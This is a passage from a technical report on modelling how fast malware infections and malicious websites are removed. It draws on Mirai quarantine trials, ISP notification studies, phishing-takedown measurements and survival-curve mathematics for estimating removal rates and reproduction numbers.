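The Mirai study covered 220 customers of one European provider. In an observational phase from June to October 2017, the provider quarantined 97 infected customers and sent them its standard message. In a trial from November 2017 to April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 40 customers to quarantine with a clearer message, 40 to an email without quarantine, and 43 to a control group that received no notice for 14 days. They also tracked infected customers of the provider's business network and its cheaper brand, neither of which sent notices.

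Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved domains and saw a page of cleanup instructions when they tried to browse. They could release themselves by filling in a form, but the provider withdrew that option after two quarantines within 30 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean within 14 days | Median infection | Average rate per day over 14 days | Rate per day implied by the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
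| Quarantine, clearer message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Quarantine, standard message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Control group | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Quarantine did better than the control group by more than chance would readily explain (log-rank test, p = 0.036), but email did not. With about 40 customers in each group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of nearly 20 percentage points, so email could still have a modest benefit. The clearer message made no detectable difference to quarantined customers.

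The quarantine rate of 0.18 per day, calculated as −ln(0.08)/14, is a rough estimate because the group was small. The true share clean within 14 days could plausibly be between 80% and 98%, which gives a range of 0.11 to 0.30 per day.

The removal rate was also far from constant. At a constant 0.18 per day, the median infection would have lasted 3.8 days, but it lasted 26 hours. By day five, 88% of the quarantined customers were clean, an average rate of 0.42 per day. Over the remaining nine days, the rate was about 0.045. In the control group, 60% were clean by day five, an average rate of 0.18 per day, and the rate then fell to about 0.048. All of the advantage from quarantine therefore came in the first five days. The later rates are based on only two removals in the quarantined group and six in the control group, so their similarity may be due to chance.

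A mixture of devices would produce this pattern. About 37% of the control group's infections appeared only once or twice and vanished from the darknet data within an hour, perhaps because somebody switched the device off or took it to another network. Other devices run all day. Infections lasted longest on the business network, where routers, security cameras and videoconferencing equipment were more common and owners had more reason to leave them on. Across the study, about half of the cameras and recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with about a fifth of the routers and storage units, but the difference was not statistically significant. As the short infections clear, longer ones make up more of those that remain, so a rate of 0.18 is too high for any infection that has already lasted a week.

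The cleanup rate understates the effect of quarantine in one respect. A quarantined device can't reach new victims, so it stops spreading Mirai at once, even if the owner hasn't cleaned it. In a spreading model, the infectious period ends when the quarantine begins, provided the device is clean by the time it leaves quarantine.

Coverage limits the benefit of quarantine, because the provider could quarantine only the customers listed in its abuse feed, which recorded about a tenth of the infections each day. If only a tenth of infected customers ever entered quarantine, the share clean within 14 days would rise from 74% to 76% across the whole network.

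The provider's total also fell much more slowly than individual infections cleared. It went from about 150 infected customers a day to fewer than 80 by the end of the trial, a net decline of about 0.004 per day over five months. Without any notice, individual infections cleared at roughly 0.10 per day. New infections were replacing nearly all of those that ended, so an analyst who estimated γ from the totals alone would have set it more than 20 times too low.

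Mirai infections declined faster worldwide. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports a peak of 600,000 infections at the end of November 2016 and about 100,000 three months later, a net decline of 0.02 per day. If the control group's removal rate applied worldwide, each infection caused about 0.8 new ones during that decline.

### What the customers did

A second trial looked at how people responded to the notices. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, randomly assigned 177 customers with Mirai-infected devices to quarantine, email or a control group, and surveyed 95 of them by phone. The notice asked recipients to take five steps: find the connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change its password.

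Of the notified customers, 92% said they had taken at least one step and 24% said they had taken all five. Taking all five raised the probability of cleanup by 32%, a smaller effect than the notice itself had. The smaller effect is plausible for malware that a restart removes, because the other steps mainly protect against the next infection and so affect the susceptible pool more than γ.

Competing malware in the home was associated with a 54% reduction in the probability of cleanup. If that is a relative reduction, a household's 80% chance of being clean within two weeks would fall to 37%, and its average removal rate would fall from 0.11 to 0.03 per day. The second infection may not be the cause, because homes with two kinds of malware may have more vulnerable devices or less attentive owners.

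Customers' own accounts may also be too favourable. Bouwmeester and colleagues listened by phone while 17 customers tried to follow the same five steps, and only four completed them all. Most thought they had found the infected device, but customers commonly did not know how to carry out a step or could not tell whether it had worked.

Of the 60 customers in the first Mirai study who remembered reading the notice, only one had updated a device's software, while 22 had disconnected a device and 22 had changed a password. In the provider's own records, about 40% of quarantined customers mentioned disconnecting a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. A device that stays unplugged has left the population, so part of what the study measured as cleanup may be retirement.

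### What else providers can do

*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) followed Mirai infections at 342 internet providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. More than three-quarters of the providers reduced the number of customer connections that exposed Telnet (remote access) or FTP (file transfer), but this had no significant effect on infections. This may be because Mirai had shifted to other entry points. Çetin and colleagues found that by 2018 its variants mostly entered through devices' web interfaces.

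General security work was associated with fewer infections. Providers in the top quarter for reducing other malware on connected devices had 48% lower Mirai infection rates than those in the bottom quarter. For Windows and other conventional malware, the difference was 29%.

These are infection levels, which depend on both how often devices become infected and how long they stay infected. If new infections arrived equally fast everywhere, a 48% lower level would mean removal was 1.9 times as fast. But providers that are good at cleanup may also supply safer routers or have more careful customers, so the study can't be used to estimate γ.

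### Malware that survives a reboot

QSnatch, the storage-device malware described earlier, shows how much of Mirai's fast removal depends on its failure to survive a restart. Rodríguez and colleagues also followed 107 Mirai infections at the same Dutch provider, and these lasted 19 days on average, compared with 108 for QSnatch. Dividing removals by total infected time gives 0.053 per day for Mirai and 0.0084 for QSnatch, a sixfold difference. (This Mirai rate is about half that of the control group in the earlier trial, partly because it includes infections that lasted for months.)

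QSnatch survives reboots by altering the device's scheduled tasks, and it changes the web address from which the device fetches updates. The manufacturer's removal guide lists 84 actions, which the provider condensed into nine steps. Yet 35 of 57 interviewed customers said the work took them an hour or less. Most of a typical 76-day infection must therefore have passed before the owner started or between failed attempts, so the removal rate here mainly measures how soon somebody acts. Most of those interviewed said they worked in IT, so ordinary households might well take longer.

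Owners can do almost nothing about some malware. XCPE, a backdoor found in cheap Android TV boxes in 2026, is part of the preinstalled software. If the owner uninstalls it, it reinstalls itself from the device's storage at the next reboot, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). For most owners, the practical remedy is to discard the box.

### How slow retirement is

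None of these field studies recorded how long the devices stayed in service, so a modeller has to assume a lifetime. If devices last seven years on average and retire at a constant rate, 0.0027 of them leave each week, or 13% a year, which gives a half-life of 4.9 years. This is slower than Conficker's decline, which was 0.009 per week in the median country and 0.005 in the slow countries. An average lifetime of three years would give 0.0064 per week, and one of ten years 0.0019.

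Mirai infections in the control group ended about 250 times as fast as devices retire at the seven-year rate, so adding retirement to γ makes no practical difference for Mirai. However, retirement may be the only way devices leave the vulnerable pool.

The constant retirement rate is doubtful, because old devices are more likely to fail than new ones. Suppose every device lasts exactly seven years and the devices now in use are evenly spread in age. Half would be gone in three and a half years and all in seven, whereas a constant rate with the same average lifetime would leave 37% in service after seven years. Real devices probably fall between these cases. Infection is unlikely to hasten retirement much, because malware of this kind seldom interferes with what the device does for its owner.

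The Boa count gives some idea of how long obsolete equipment stays in use, but it can't be used to calculate a retirement rate. Manufacturers kept putting Boa into new products long after 2005, so many of the 500,000 hosts are much younger than the software. Trend Micro's finding that routers were still compromised two years after VPNFilter, an earlier wave of router malware, is easier to interpret. If routers last seven years on average, about 75% of them would still have been in service.

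### The device botnets of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent botnets grew by infecting devices from this long-lived vulnerable supply. Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, infects routers and video recorders. Its offshoot Kimwolf infects Android devices, mainly TV boxes. In March 2026, an international operation disrupted the control servers of these two and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The US Department of Justice said at the time that the four had infected more than three million devices.

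The botnets soon had replacements. Only 9% of Aisuru's reported control addresses survived the operation, but within four months the number of reported addresses was more than double its earlier level. Censys took these figures from a public list compiled by volunteers, so they are more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size. Nokia, which helped with the operation, found that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets. The number of devices available for attacks on a given day rose from roughly 1 million to 8–9 million.

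Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second. The March operation can't easily explain this drop by itself, because it came before both quarters.

As with the Heartbleed counts, totals from different observers can't be combined into a removal rate. NETSCOUT's *DDoS-Capable Botnets* identified 819,435 distinct machines in the first half of 2026, about a tenth of what Nokia reports for a single day. The two observers evidently count different things or see different parts of the internet.

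Closing Kimwolf's route to new victims may have done more against the botnet than any cleanup. Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections, and a flaw in those services let it reach other devices in the same home. After the security company Synthient described the flaw in January 2026, dozens of these services fixed it, and Kimwolf broke into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). In a model, these fixes lower β but don't raise the removal rate, because they did not remove the malware from devices that already had it.

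### Infected before sale

XCPE needs a different equation, because its victims bought their devices already infected. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that the manufacturer, Videostrong, built the backdoor deliberately and sold criminals access to more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Growth in such a population depends on sales. If s infected devices enter service each year and a fraction of the stock retires at rate δ, then:

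dI/dt = s − δI

The stock of infected boxes settles at s/δ, where s is the number of infected boxes sold each year and δ is the yearly retirement rate. With a seven-year average life, sales of about 186,000 boxes a year would sustain 1.3 million infected boxes indefinitely, even though no box infects another and the reproduction number is zero. If sales stopped, half the boxes would still be in use nearly five years later.

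In late October 2026, Google and its partners took down the servers that controlled the boxes. That ended the operators' access, but a box that shipped with the backdoor in its software presumably still has the backdoor until somebody replaces the software or the box. Google expects the takedown to cut off at least 10 million other compromised devices, because it also removed servers belonging to Videostrong's criminal customers.

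### Legal duties to supply updates

Laws that require updates could shorten the time devices stay vulnerable. In the United States, a 2020 law sets security standards only for connected devices that the government buys, and the federal labelling scheme for consumer devices is voluntary. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to provide security updates for at least five years in most cases. As adopted, its main duties apply from December 2027.

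An update of this kind affects both durations in the model because it closes the flaw and, since installing it normally restarts the device, also ends an infection that exists only in memory. But if devices were retired at a constant rate, with an average life of seven years, 49% would still be in service when five years of support ran out. Devices sold before the duties apply may never get updates, and on the same assumption more than a third of those bought in late 2027 would still be in use in late 2034.

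## Takedown: how long malicious sites stay online

A hosting company can switch off a malicious website or rented server, sometimes within minutes, whereas only the owner can clean an infected camera. If the infected units in a model are sites, servers or accounts, takedown makes up most of the removal rate γ. The best measurements are of phishing sites, which imitate a bank or another company to steal passwords, and of sites that distribute malware.

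### From launch to disappearance

An attacker sets up a site and sends out links to it. A security company, a bank or a recipient then notices the site and reports it. The hosting company can delete the pages or close the account. The registrar that sold the domain name, or the registry that runs its ending (such as .com or .top), can stop the name from working. Each study covers a different part of this process, so two studies can report very different durations for similar sites.

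*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) timed victims' visits to phishing pages. Many such pages load images from the company they imitate, so a large financial company could log who opened them. In the year to September 2019, anti-phishing organisations detected an attack on average nine hours after the first victim arrived. Browser warnings peaked seven hours after that, and the last victim arrived 21 hours after the first.

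A site can be online for longer than those 21 hours, because it can stay up long after people have stopped clicking on the link, and because the log missed any victims who came before the page loaded one of the company's images. Some campaigns also lasted much longer than the average, staying online for as long as nine months. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims.

Detection often leads first to a blocklist entry, which makes browsers warn visitors but leaves the site online. In the same study, 38% of victim visits came after detection. Lee and colleagues found that Google's blocklist contained only 18% of the phishing addresses they followed, and that 84% of those entries came after the site had gone. Sites that were still up when Google listed them stayed up another 7.2 days on average, so listing and removal are separate events. This average isn't evidence that listing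 prolongs a site's life, because when a blocklist is slow, the sites still up at listing are mostly long-lived ones. In a spreading model, a blocklist entry lowers the infection rate β and leaves γ unchanged.

### Most sites last hours and some last weeks

Lee and colleagues checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour over five months, starting when each appeared in an industry feed. They treated a site as gone after three consecutive failed checks. Half the sites disappeared within 5.46 hours, but the mean lifetime was 54 hours and the longest was 38 days. About 3.2% came back after three failures. The removal rate works out to 3.0 per day from the median lifetime and 0.44 per day from the mean.

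The mean of 54 hours is less reliable than the median. Checking a site every half hour for 54 hours would take 108 visits, but the crawler averaged fewer than ten visits per address, so it must have checked many long-lived sites less often than planned. The paper also gives mean lifetimes of 56 hours for the sites on Google's list and 36 hours for the others, which combine to 40 hours rather than 54. A mean of 40 hours would give a rate of 0.61 per day, so a modeller should treat 0.44 as one end of a range.

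Of the 90,356 phishing domains that imitated the ten most targeted brands, 67% went offline through a DNS failure, meaning that the name no longer led to a server. A DNS failure doesn't show who acted, because a registrar, a registry, a hosting service or the attacker could have removed the name. NetBeacon Institute's *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (2026) describes the same difficulty in current monitoring. When a site returns an "access forbidden" error, for example, the host may have suspended the account, or the site may be refusing visitors from the monitor's country.

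The reason a site went offline matters if the measured rate is used to model an operator who wants to stay online. Phishers may abandon a site once they have the passwords they wanted, and a rate that includes those sites overstates how fast defenders take sites down.

Another 27% of the domains returned "page not found", but some of these may still have been malicious, because attackers sometimes fake that message. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* studied websites infected by the Asprox botnet, which kept a shared list of visitors it had already served and showed them error pages when they returned. The researchers had to use new internet addresses to check whether the malware was still there. The botnet's operators later abandoned one set of links and used the same infected sites for other scams through new links, so a study that watched only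 the old links would have wrongly recorded those sites as taken down.

Lee and colleagues conclude that phishers prolong a site's life by changing its appearance. Sites with more than 100 visual changes had a median life of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those with one change. But the sites were checked every 30 minutes, so a site had to survive for at least 50 hours before 100 changes could be recorded. Longer-lived sites would therefore show more changes even if the changes did nothing to keep them online.

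*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports much shorter lifetimes for domains that criminals registered for phishing between August 2023 and January 2024. These domains lasted little more than an hour on average after appearing on a blocklist. However, the sample included only domains that a registrar or registry suspended within a month. It also left out legitimate websites that attackers had broken into. A registrar can't suspend those without cutting off the owner's business, so the host or the owner has to remove the malicious content. The one-hour figure therefore describes how fast registrars act when they do act, and is far too short to use for phishing sites in general.

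### What a report adds

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether reporting malicious websites gets them cleaned up faster. In late 2011, for websites that volunteers had reported for distributing malware, they sent some of the affected parties a detailed notice, some a minimal one and some nothing.

After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without a notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%, which correspond to average removal rates of 0.060 and 0.037 per day. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of the difference arose on the first day. Minimal notices made little difference, and a second notice from another sender had no additional effect. Each of the two main groups had only about 50 sites, so the true difference after 16 days could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 percentage points.

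The Asprox study was larger and assigned sites at random. Between December 2014 and February 2015, the researchers reported 240 infected sites to the sites' owners and hosting companies, and left 246 unreported as a control group. The reports were identical except for the sender, which was an unknown individual, a university or StopBadware, an established anti-malware organisation.

| Group | Clean after 16 days, first wave | Clean after 16 days, second wave |
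|---|---|---|
| No report | 35% | 26% |
| Report from an individual | 70% | 49% |
| Report from a university | 65% | 44% |
| Report from StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

In the second wave, which included most of the sites, reports doubled the average removal rate from 0.019 to 0.040 per day. The sender's reputation made no detectable difference. The groups in the first wave had only about 20 sites each, so the higher figure for StopBadware could be due to chance. Cleanup was slower in the second wave, probably because the botnet had made the infection harder for providers to confirm.

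Most of the effect must have come through the hosting companies, because 173 of the 240 messages to site owners bounced. A company's silence didn't mean that it had ignored the report, since 48% of the sites where nobody replied were clean after 16 days.

*Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study, found slower rates. It analysed 760,935 hijackings that Google detected on legitimate websites between July 2014 and June 2015. Of the sites, 6.6% were clean within a day, 28% within two weeks and 41% within a month. The average removal rate was 0.023 per day in the first two weeks and 0.013 in the following two. Google rechecked many sites only every 14 days, so some were clean earlier than the data show.

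Google always gave some kind of warning, so the study has no group without notices. It can only compare one kind with another:

- Where Google merely labelled the site in search results, 43% of owners eventually cleaned it.
- Where browsers also blocked visitors and Google emailed the domain's registered contact, 55% did.
- Where the owner had signed up for Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, and received a direct message with examples of the malicious code, 77% to 82% did.

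Owners who sign up may be more capable than others, which would exaggerate the benefit of the message. Li and colleagues checked this using incidents in which the owner had signed up but Google's systems sent no message. After two weeks, these owners had cleaned only about four percentage points more of their sites than owners who had never signed up, whereas the message was associated with a gain of 15 to 20 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the message. Within 30 days, attackers had compromised 12% of the cleaned sites again.

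Reports seem to matter less for phishing domains. Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 of them to 22 registrars, and these lasted 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for unreported domains. They suggest that the registrars already subscribed to the feeds that listed the domains, or that others were reporting them at the same time. The comparison therefore measures the effect of one more report, and is little help in predicting what would happen to a site that nobody reported. It also can't show whether reports cause suspensions that would not otherwise happen, because the sample included only suspended domains.

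### Providers that act in minutes and providers that never act

The most detailed comparison of hosting companies, *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks*, dates from 2018. It comes from the Swiss organisation abuse.ch, whose URLhaus project collects the addresses of sites that distribute malware and automatically reports them to the hosts. The study covers 38,924 reports to more than 600 companies. On average, a site went offline three days and two hours after the report. Thirteen companies reacted within an hour on average and 104 within six hours, while the slowest took almost 20 days. Some reports never reached anyone because the address for complaints did not exist, the mailbox was full, or a spam filter rejected the message for containing a malicious link.

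That average leaves out every site that was still online, including some that had been active for more than three months. This omission can be misleading, as in the listing for Criticalcase, an Italian host. On 1 October 2018, it had 151 live malware addresses and an average reaction time of 21 hours and 58 minutes, one of the fastest among the hosts with the most live malware. Both figures were unchanged on 20 January 2019. Unless the entry was out of date, the host had removed some sites within a day but none of the 151 still live over the next 16 weeks.

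By that January the overall average had risen to eight days and ten hours, according to abuse.ch (2019). The rise does not necessarily mean that hosts had become slower, because the first measurement came about two months after timing began and could not include any removal that took longer than that. Slower removals entered the average as they happened.

Estimating the mean lifetime from the number of live sites avoids this problem. If that number is steady, the mean lifetime equals the number of live sites divided by the number of new ones per day. URLhaus counted 4,000 to 5,000 live sites on a typical day and received about 300 new ones, which implies a mean lifetime of 13 to 17 days and a removal rate of 0.06 to 0.08 per day. The published average of eight days would give a rate of 0.12. Nearly all the sites eventually go offline. abuse.ch's *The Impact of Your Contributions* reports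 that 3.18 million of the 3.2 million malware sites shared by users are down.

Cleanup rates also differ between hosts within a single malware family. In the Asprox study, the US company InMotion cleaned all 14 of its infected sites within 16 days, while the French company OVH cleaned 8 of 38. These figures mix reported and unreported sites, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A modeller who knows which providers will host the units should use those providers' rates. If the units can move, the slow providers matter most, because sites accumulate where they last longest.

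Hosting companies rarely look for infections themselves. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set up websites with 22 hosting companies and simulated break-ins that free tools could detect. Only one company contacted the researchers within 25 days.

In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) compared the removal of several kinds of content and explained the differences by who had a reason to act. Material came down promptly where the people complaining were highly motivated and persistent, as banks are about phishing. Where incentives were weak, removal was slow or hardly happened. Images of child sexual abuse stayed online far longer than phishing sites, even though they are clearly illegal. A removal rate measured on phishing sites therefore reflects the efforts of companies that lose money every hour a site is up, and it may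 not apply to sites that harm nobody in particular.

Since 5 April 2024, contracts have required registrars and registries to act against abuse of domain names, according to *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting* from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. Recent figures from DNSRF, a research group that tracks what happens to reported domains, show that registries and registrars dealt with fewer than 80% of reports within 24 hours, which puts the average removal rate over that day below 1.6 per day.

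NiceNIC (2026), a registrar, says it suspended 79% of the 10,314 domains named in complaints in April 2026. It gives an average response time of 2.0 days, but a response need not be a suspension. Some of the remaining domains may not have been malicious, and others may have been reported too late in the month for a decision.

Such percentages also depend on how long a monitor keeps watching and what it checks. NetBeacon's reporting tool checks only for domain suspensions and stops after seven days, while its measurement project also checks the site's content and continues for 30 days. The institute puts the gain from counting late removals and removed content at about 30%.

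Removal can be slow even when the host is a large cloud company. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied domains whose owners had given up a cloud service but left the domain name pointing to it, which let attackers claim the service and publish on the owner's domain. Many owners corrected the mistake within 15 days, but more than a third of the hijacks lasted longer than 65 days.

| Data | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average removal rate per day |
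|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites of all kinds | listing in an industry feed | site stops responding | 0.44–0.61 |
| Malware-distribution sites, 2018–19 | submission to URLhaus | site goes offline | 0.06–0.08 |
| Asprox websites, reported (second wave) | report | malware gone | 0.040 over 16 days |
| Asprox websites, unreported (second wave) | start of tracking | malware gone | 0.019 over 16 days |
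| Hijacked websites, 2014–15 | detection by Google | Google confirms cleanup | 0.023 over 14 days |
| Domains left pointing to old cloud services | first malicious page | owner corrects the domain | under 0.017 over 65 days |

All these measurements except the last start at or after detection, so they leave out the time a site was online before that. This omission is small for phishing, where nine hours to detection is short compared with a mean lifetime of 54 hours, but it could be large for a server that sends no spam and so attracts little attention.

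### Why fast takedown need not shrink a campaign

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, concluded that removal helps against phishing but isn't fast enough to solve the problem. One gang, known as rock-phish, made single removals almost irrelevant by connecting a pool of domain names to a pool of hijacked machines, so that a link kept working as long as one machine was left. The gang's domain names lasted 95 hours on average and its machines 172 hours, compared with 62 hours for ordinary phishing sites. The gang replaced both fast enough to have working sites every day.

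The defenders did not coordinate their response. In a presentation of the study, Moore showed that the daily numbers of rock-phish domains and machines removed were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.14). The gang later switched its domains frequently to a new set of five machines. Moore's *Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* reports that the gang used about 400 internet addresses a week, which made taking down individual machines impractical.

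Replacing a lost domain is still cheap, and nearly half of the phishing domains that Nosyk and colleagues studied cost $2 or less. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and registrars that let customers register domains or open accounts programmatically had about five times as many. A registrar's speed in suspending domains made almost no difference to the number of malicious registrations it attracted. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that phishers expect to lose their domains and choose a registrar by the price of replacements.

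Suppose an attacker wants one site online at all times and needs an hour to replace it. If sites last 54 hours on average, the attacker has a site online 98% of the time and uses 13 domains a month, at a cost of $26. If defenders cut the average lifetime to 5.4 hours, the attacker still has a site online 84% of the time, but needs 112 domains a month, at a cost of $225. Removing sites ten times as fast therefore reduces the time victims can reach one by only 14%. An attacker who prepares replacements in advance would lose no time.

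An attacker limited to $26 a month, however, gets thirteen sites lasting 5.4 hours each, which provide only 70 hours online, about 10% of the month. Faster takedown shrinks a campaign when money, accounts or labour limit the number of replacements.

A model can record this by keeping removal and replacement in separate terms. Let I be the number of live sites, γ the removal rate of a single site, and ρ the average number of replacements the operator sets up for each site removed. If nothing else adds sites, then:

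dI/dt = −γI + ργI = −(1 − ρ)γI

With γ = 0.44 per day and no replacement, half the sites are gone in 1.6 days. If the operator replaces 95% of the removed sites (ρ = 0.95), the number of live sites falls by only 2.2% per day and takes a month to halve. At ρ = 1 the campaign stays the same size whatever γ is. Above 1 it grows, and faster takedown makes it grow faster, but this can't continue for long because the operator would run out of money or accounts. If the operator instead adds a fixed number of sites s per day, however many defenders remove, the campaign settles at s/γ sites, as with the TV boxes infected before sale, so doubling the removal rate halves its size.

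Keeping the terms separate also shows which defences affect each one. A better abuse desk raises γ. Identity checks or higher domain prices lower ρ or s, but don't affect sites already online. The decline of a whole campaign gives only the combined value (1 − ρ)γ, so, like Conficker's net decline, it should not be used as γ.

A removal rate measured per file can hide the fact that attackers replace the files. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked malicious PDF files that attackers uploaded to other people's websites and storage services. Attackers kept uploading new files to the same hosts, so the abuse of a host lasted around nine months on average, longer than a typical file stayed online. The true average for hosts is longer, because 1,818 domains received new files throughout the 13 months of the study. A model of how long attackers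 keep access to a host therefore needs the removal rate for hosts, which was below 0.004 per day, since the rate for files would describe how often attackers had to upload again.

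## When removal times vary widely

The removal rate for phishing sites is 3.0 per day when computed from their median lifetime, but 0.44 to 0.61 per day when computed from the mean. A constant rate can't match both the median and the mean. Whether malware keeps spreading depends on the mean lifetime, but how fast it grows depends on the whole survival curve, so a constant rate that matches the mean can still give a badly wrong forecast of growth.

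### Why R depends on the mean

Suppose every infected host (a machine, site or account) causes β new infections per day for as long as it lasts. If S(a) is the share of infections that reach age a, an average infection causes βS(a) new ones per day at that age. Adding these up over all ages gives the reproduction number:

R = β ∫ S(a) da = β × mean lifetime

The second step holds because the area under a survival curve is the mean lifetime, whether or not the hazard is constant. A host that lasts 100 days adds a hundred times as much to the mean as one that lasts a day, whereas the median doesn't depend on how long the slower half takes.

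Phishing sites do not copy themselves, but their lifetimes show how large the error can be. A constant rate fitted to the median of 5.46 hours implies a mean of 7.9 hours. Lee and colleagues report a mean of 54 hours, about seven times as long, though their subgroup figures imply 40 hours, about five times as long. Malware living on hosts with these lifetimes would therefore have an R five to seven times the value calculated from the median. The roughly 12% of sites that stayed up for more than 4.5 days lasted 274 hours on average and account for 61% to 82% of all time online, depending on which mean is right.

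### A worked mixture

If 90% of hosts keep an infection for one day on average and 10% keep it for 100 days, and each group has its own constant removal rate, the mean lifetime is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 days, but the median is only 0.8 days. With a β of 0.2 per day, R is 2.2, and the slower 10% of hosts contribute 2.0 of that. A constant rate fitted to the median gives an R of 0.23, which would mean the malware dies out almost at once.

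A constant rate fitted to the mean gets R right and the speed wrong. When infections grow steadily at a rate r per day, fewer hosts became infected a days ago than today, by a factor of e^(−ra). The growth rate is therefore the value of r that solves

1 = β ∫ e^(−ra) S(a) da

For the mixture, the equation becomes 1 = 0.2 × [0.9/(1 + r) + 0.1/(0.01 + r)], which gives r = 0.0143 per day. For a constant removal rate γ, it reduces to r = β − γ, which gives 0.108 per day when the mean removal time is the same.

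| Model | Mean lifetime | R | Course of the outbreak | Chance that one infection starts a lasting outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 10.9 days | 2.2 | doubles in 48 days | 7% |
| Constant rate, same mean | 10.9 days | 2.2 | doubles in 6 days | 54% |
| Constant rate, same median | 1.2 days | 0.23 | halves in about a day | 0% |

Growth is slow because the hosts that are removed slowly cause most of the new infections and take months to do it. The generation time, which is the average time between a host's infection and the infections it causes, is 92 days in the mixture. With a constant removal rate, it equals the mean lifetime, here 10.9 days. In general, it is half the mean lifetime times (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the lifetimes divided by their mean. *Validity of Markovian modeling for transient memory-dependent epidemic dynamics* (2023) finds that a constant-rate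 model can follow an outbreak through its early phase only if the mean generation time equals the mean removal time.

Infection counts from the first week can be especially misleading. If 100 randomly chosen hosts become infected on the same day, the total falls to about 17 within a week because most of the infections are short. An observer who stopped then would conclude that the malware was dying out. The total then starts to grow and returns to 100 about 134 days after the initial infections.

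The reverse mistake can occur when inferring R from growth. An analyst who saw the outbreak double every 48 days and assumed a constant removal rate, with a mean removal time of 10.9 days, would estimate R at 1.16 instead of 2.2 and expect a 14% cut in β to stop the spread, when the cut needed is 54%.

The far end of the tail also affects R much more than the growth rate. If the slow hosts lasted 1,000 days instead of 100, R would rise from 2.2 to 20, but the doubling time would only shorten from 48 days to 30. Few infections in a growing outbreak are very old, so how long those last has little effect on growth. A rough idea of the tail may be enough to forecast the next few months, but to judge whether the spread can sustain itself, the modeller needs the mean removal time across all hosts, including the slowest.

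Defenders gain most by removing the slow hosts sooner. Halving the lifetime of the fast 90% lowers R only from 2.2 to 2.1, although it halves the median. Halving the lifetime of the slow 10% lowers R to 1.2 and leaves the median almost unchanged. Limiting every infection to 30 days would affect about 7% of infections and lower R to 0.7.

These results assume that targets never run out, that the malware infects fast and slow hosts in proportion to their numbers, and that all infected hosts spread it equally fast. The last two assumptions could easily be wrong. If 20% of new infections were on slow hosts, perhaps because neglected machines are easier to break into, R would be 4.2. If slow hosts were mostly idle and spread the malware at only 0.05 per day, R would be 0.68. A modeller should therefore check whether slow hosts differ from fast ones in how often they become infected and how much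 they spread the malware.

### Why the hazard falls

In the mixture, no host's own removal rate ever changes. The average rate across all infected hosts nevertheless depends on when somebody measures it:

| Moment of measurement | Slow hosts among the infected | Removal rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| A new batch of infections | 10% | 0.90 |
| Steady growth at β = 0.2 | 82% | 0.19 |
| Constant total | 92% | 0.092 |
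| A week after new infections stop | over 99% | 0.010 |

Only the third of these values is the reciprocal of the mean lifetime. A rate measured in one phase of an outbreak can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in another.

A falling hazard can arise because hosts differ, but even identical hosts can produce it if each becomes harder to clean as its infection ages. This could happen if, for example, an owner who ignores the first warning tends to ignore later ones. Both causes can produce exactly the same survival curve, so a falling hazard does not prove that the hosts differ. The eightfold slowdown in Heartbleed patching fits either explanation.

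Data on repeated infections would help to distinguish a mixture of fast and slow hosts from hosts that are all alike. In the mixture, a host that once stayed infected for more than ten days is almost certainly a slow one, so its next infection should last 100 days on average. If all hosts were alike, its next infection should last 10.9 days on average. Studies that follow addresses instead of machines or customers can't make this comparison.

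Separate survival curves for each device type, owner or provider also help explain why the hazard falls. If the hazard is constant within each group, differences between groups explain the fall. If it still falls within groups, the cause may be age or unrecorded differences. In the Mirai trial, more cameras and recorders than routers were still infected after two weeks. This suggests differences between hosts, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

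Under the assumptions above, R and early growth depend only on the survival curve, so the cause of the variation does not change them, but it does affect what defenders should do. If the slow hosts are a fixed group, protecting them from infection lowers R from 2.2 to 0.18. If any infection can become a long one, defenders have no such group to protect and have to act early on every infection.

A fixed group of slow hosts can also run out of uninfected members. Once half of the group is infected, R has fallen to about 1.2, even though nearly 95% of all hosts may still be uninfected. A model that treats every host as average would therefore predict a much larger outbreak.

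### Power-law tails and infinite means

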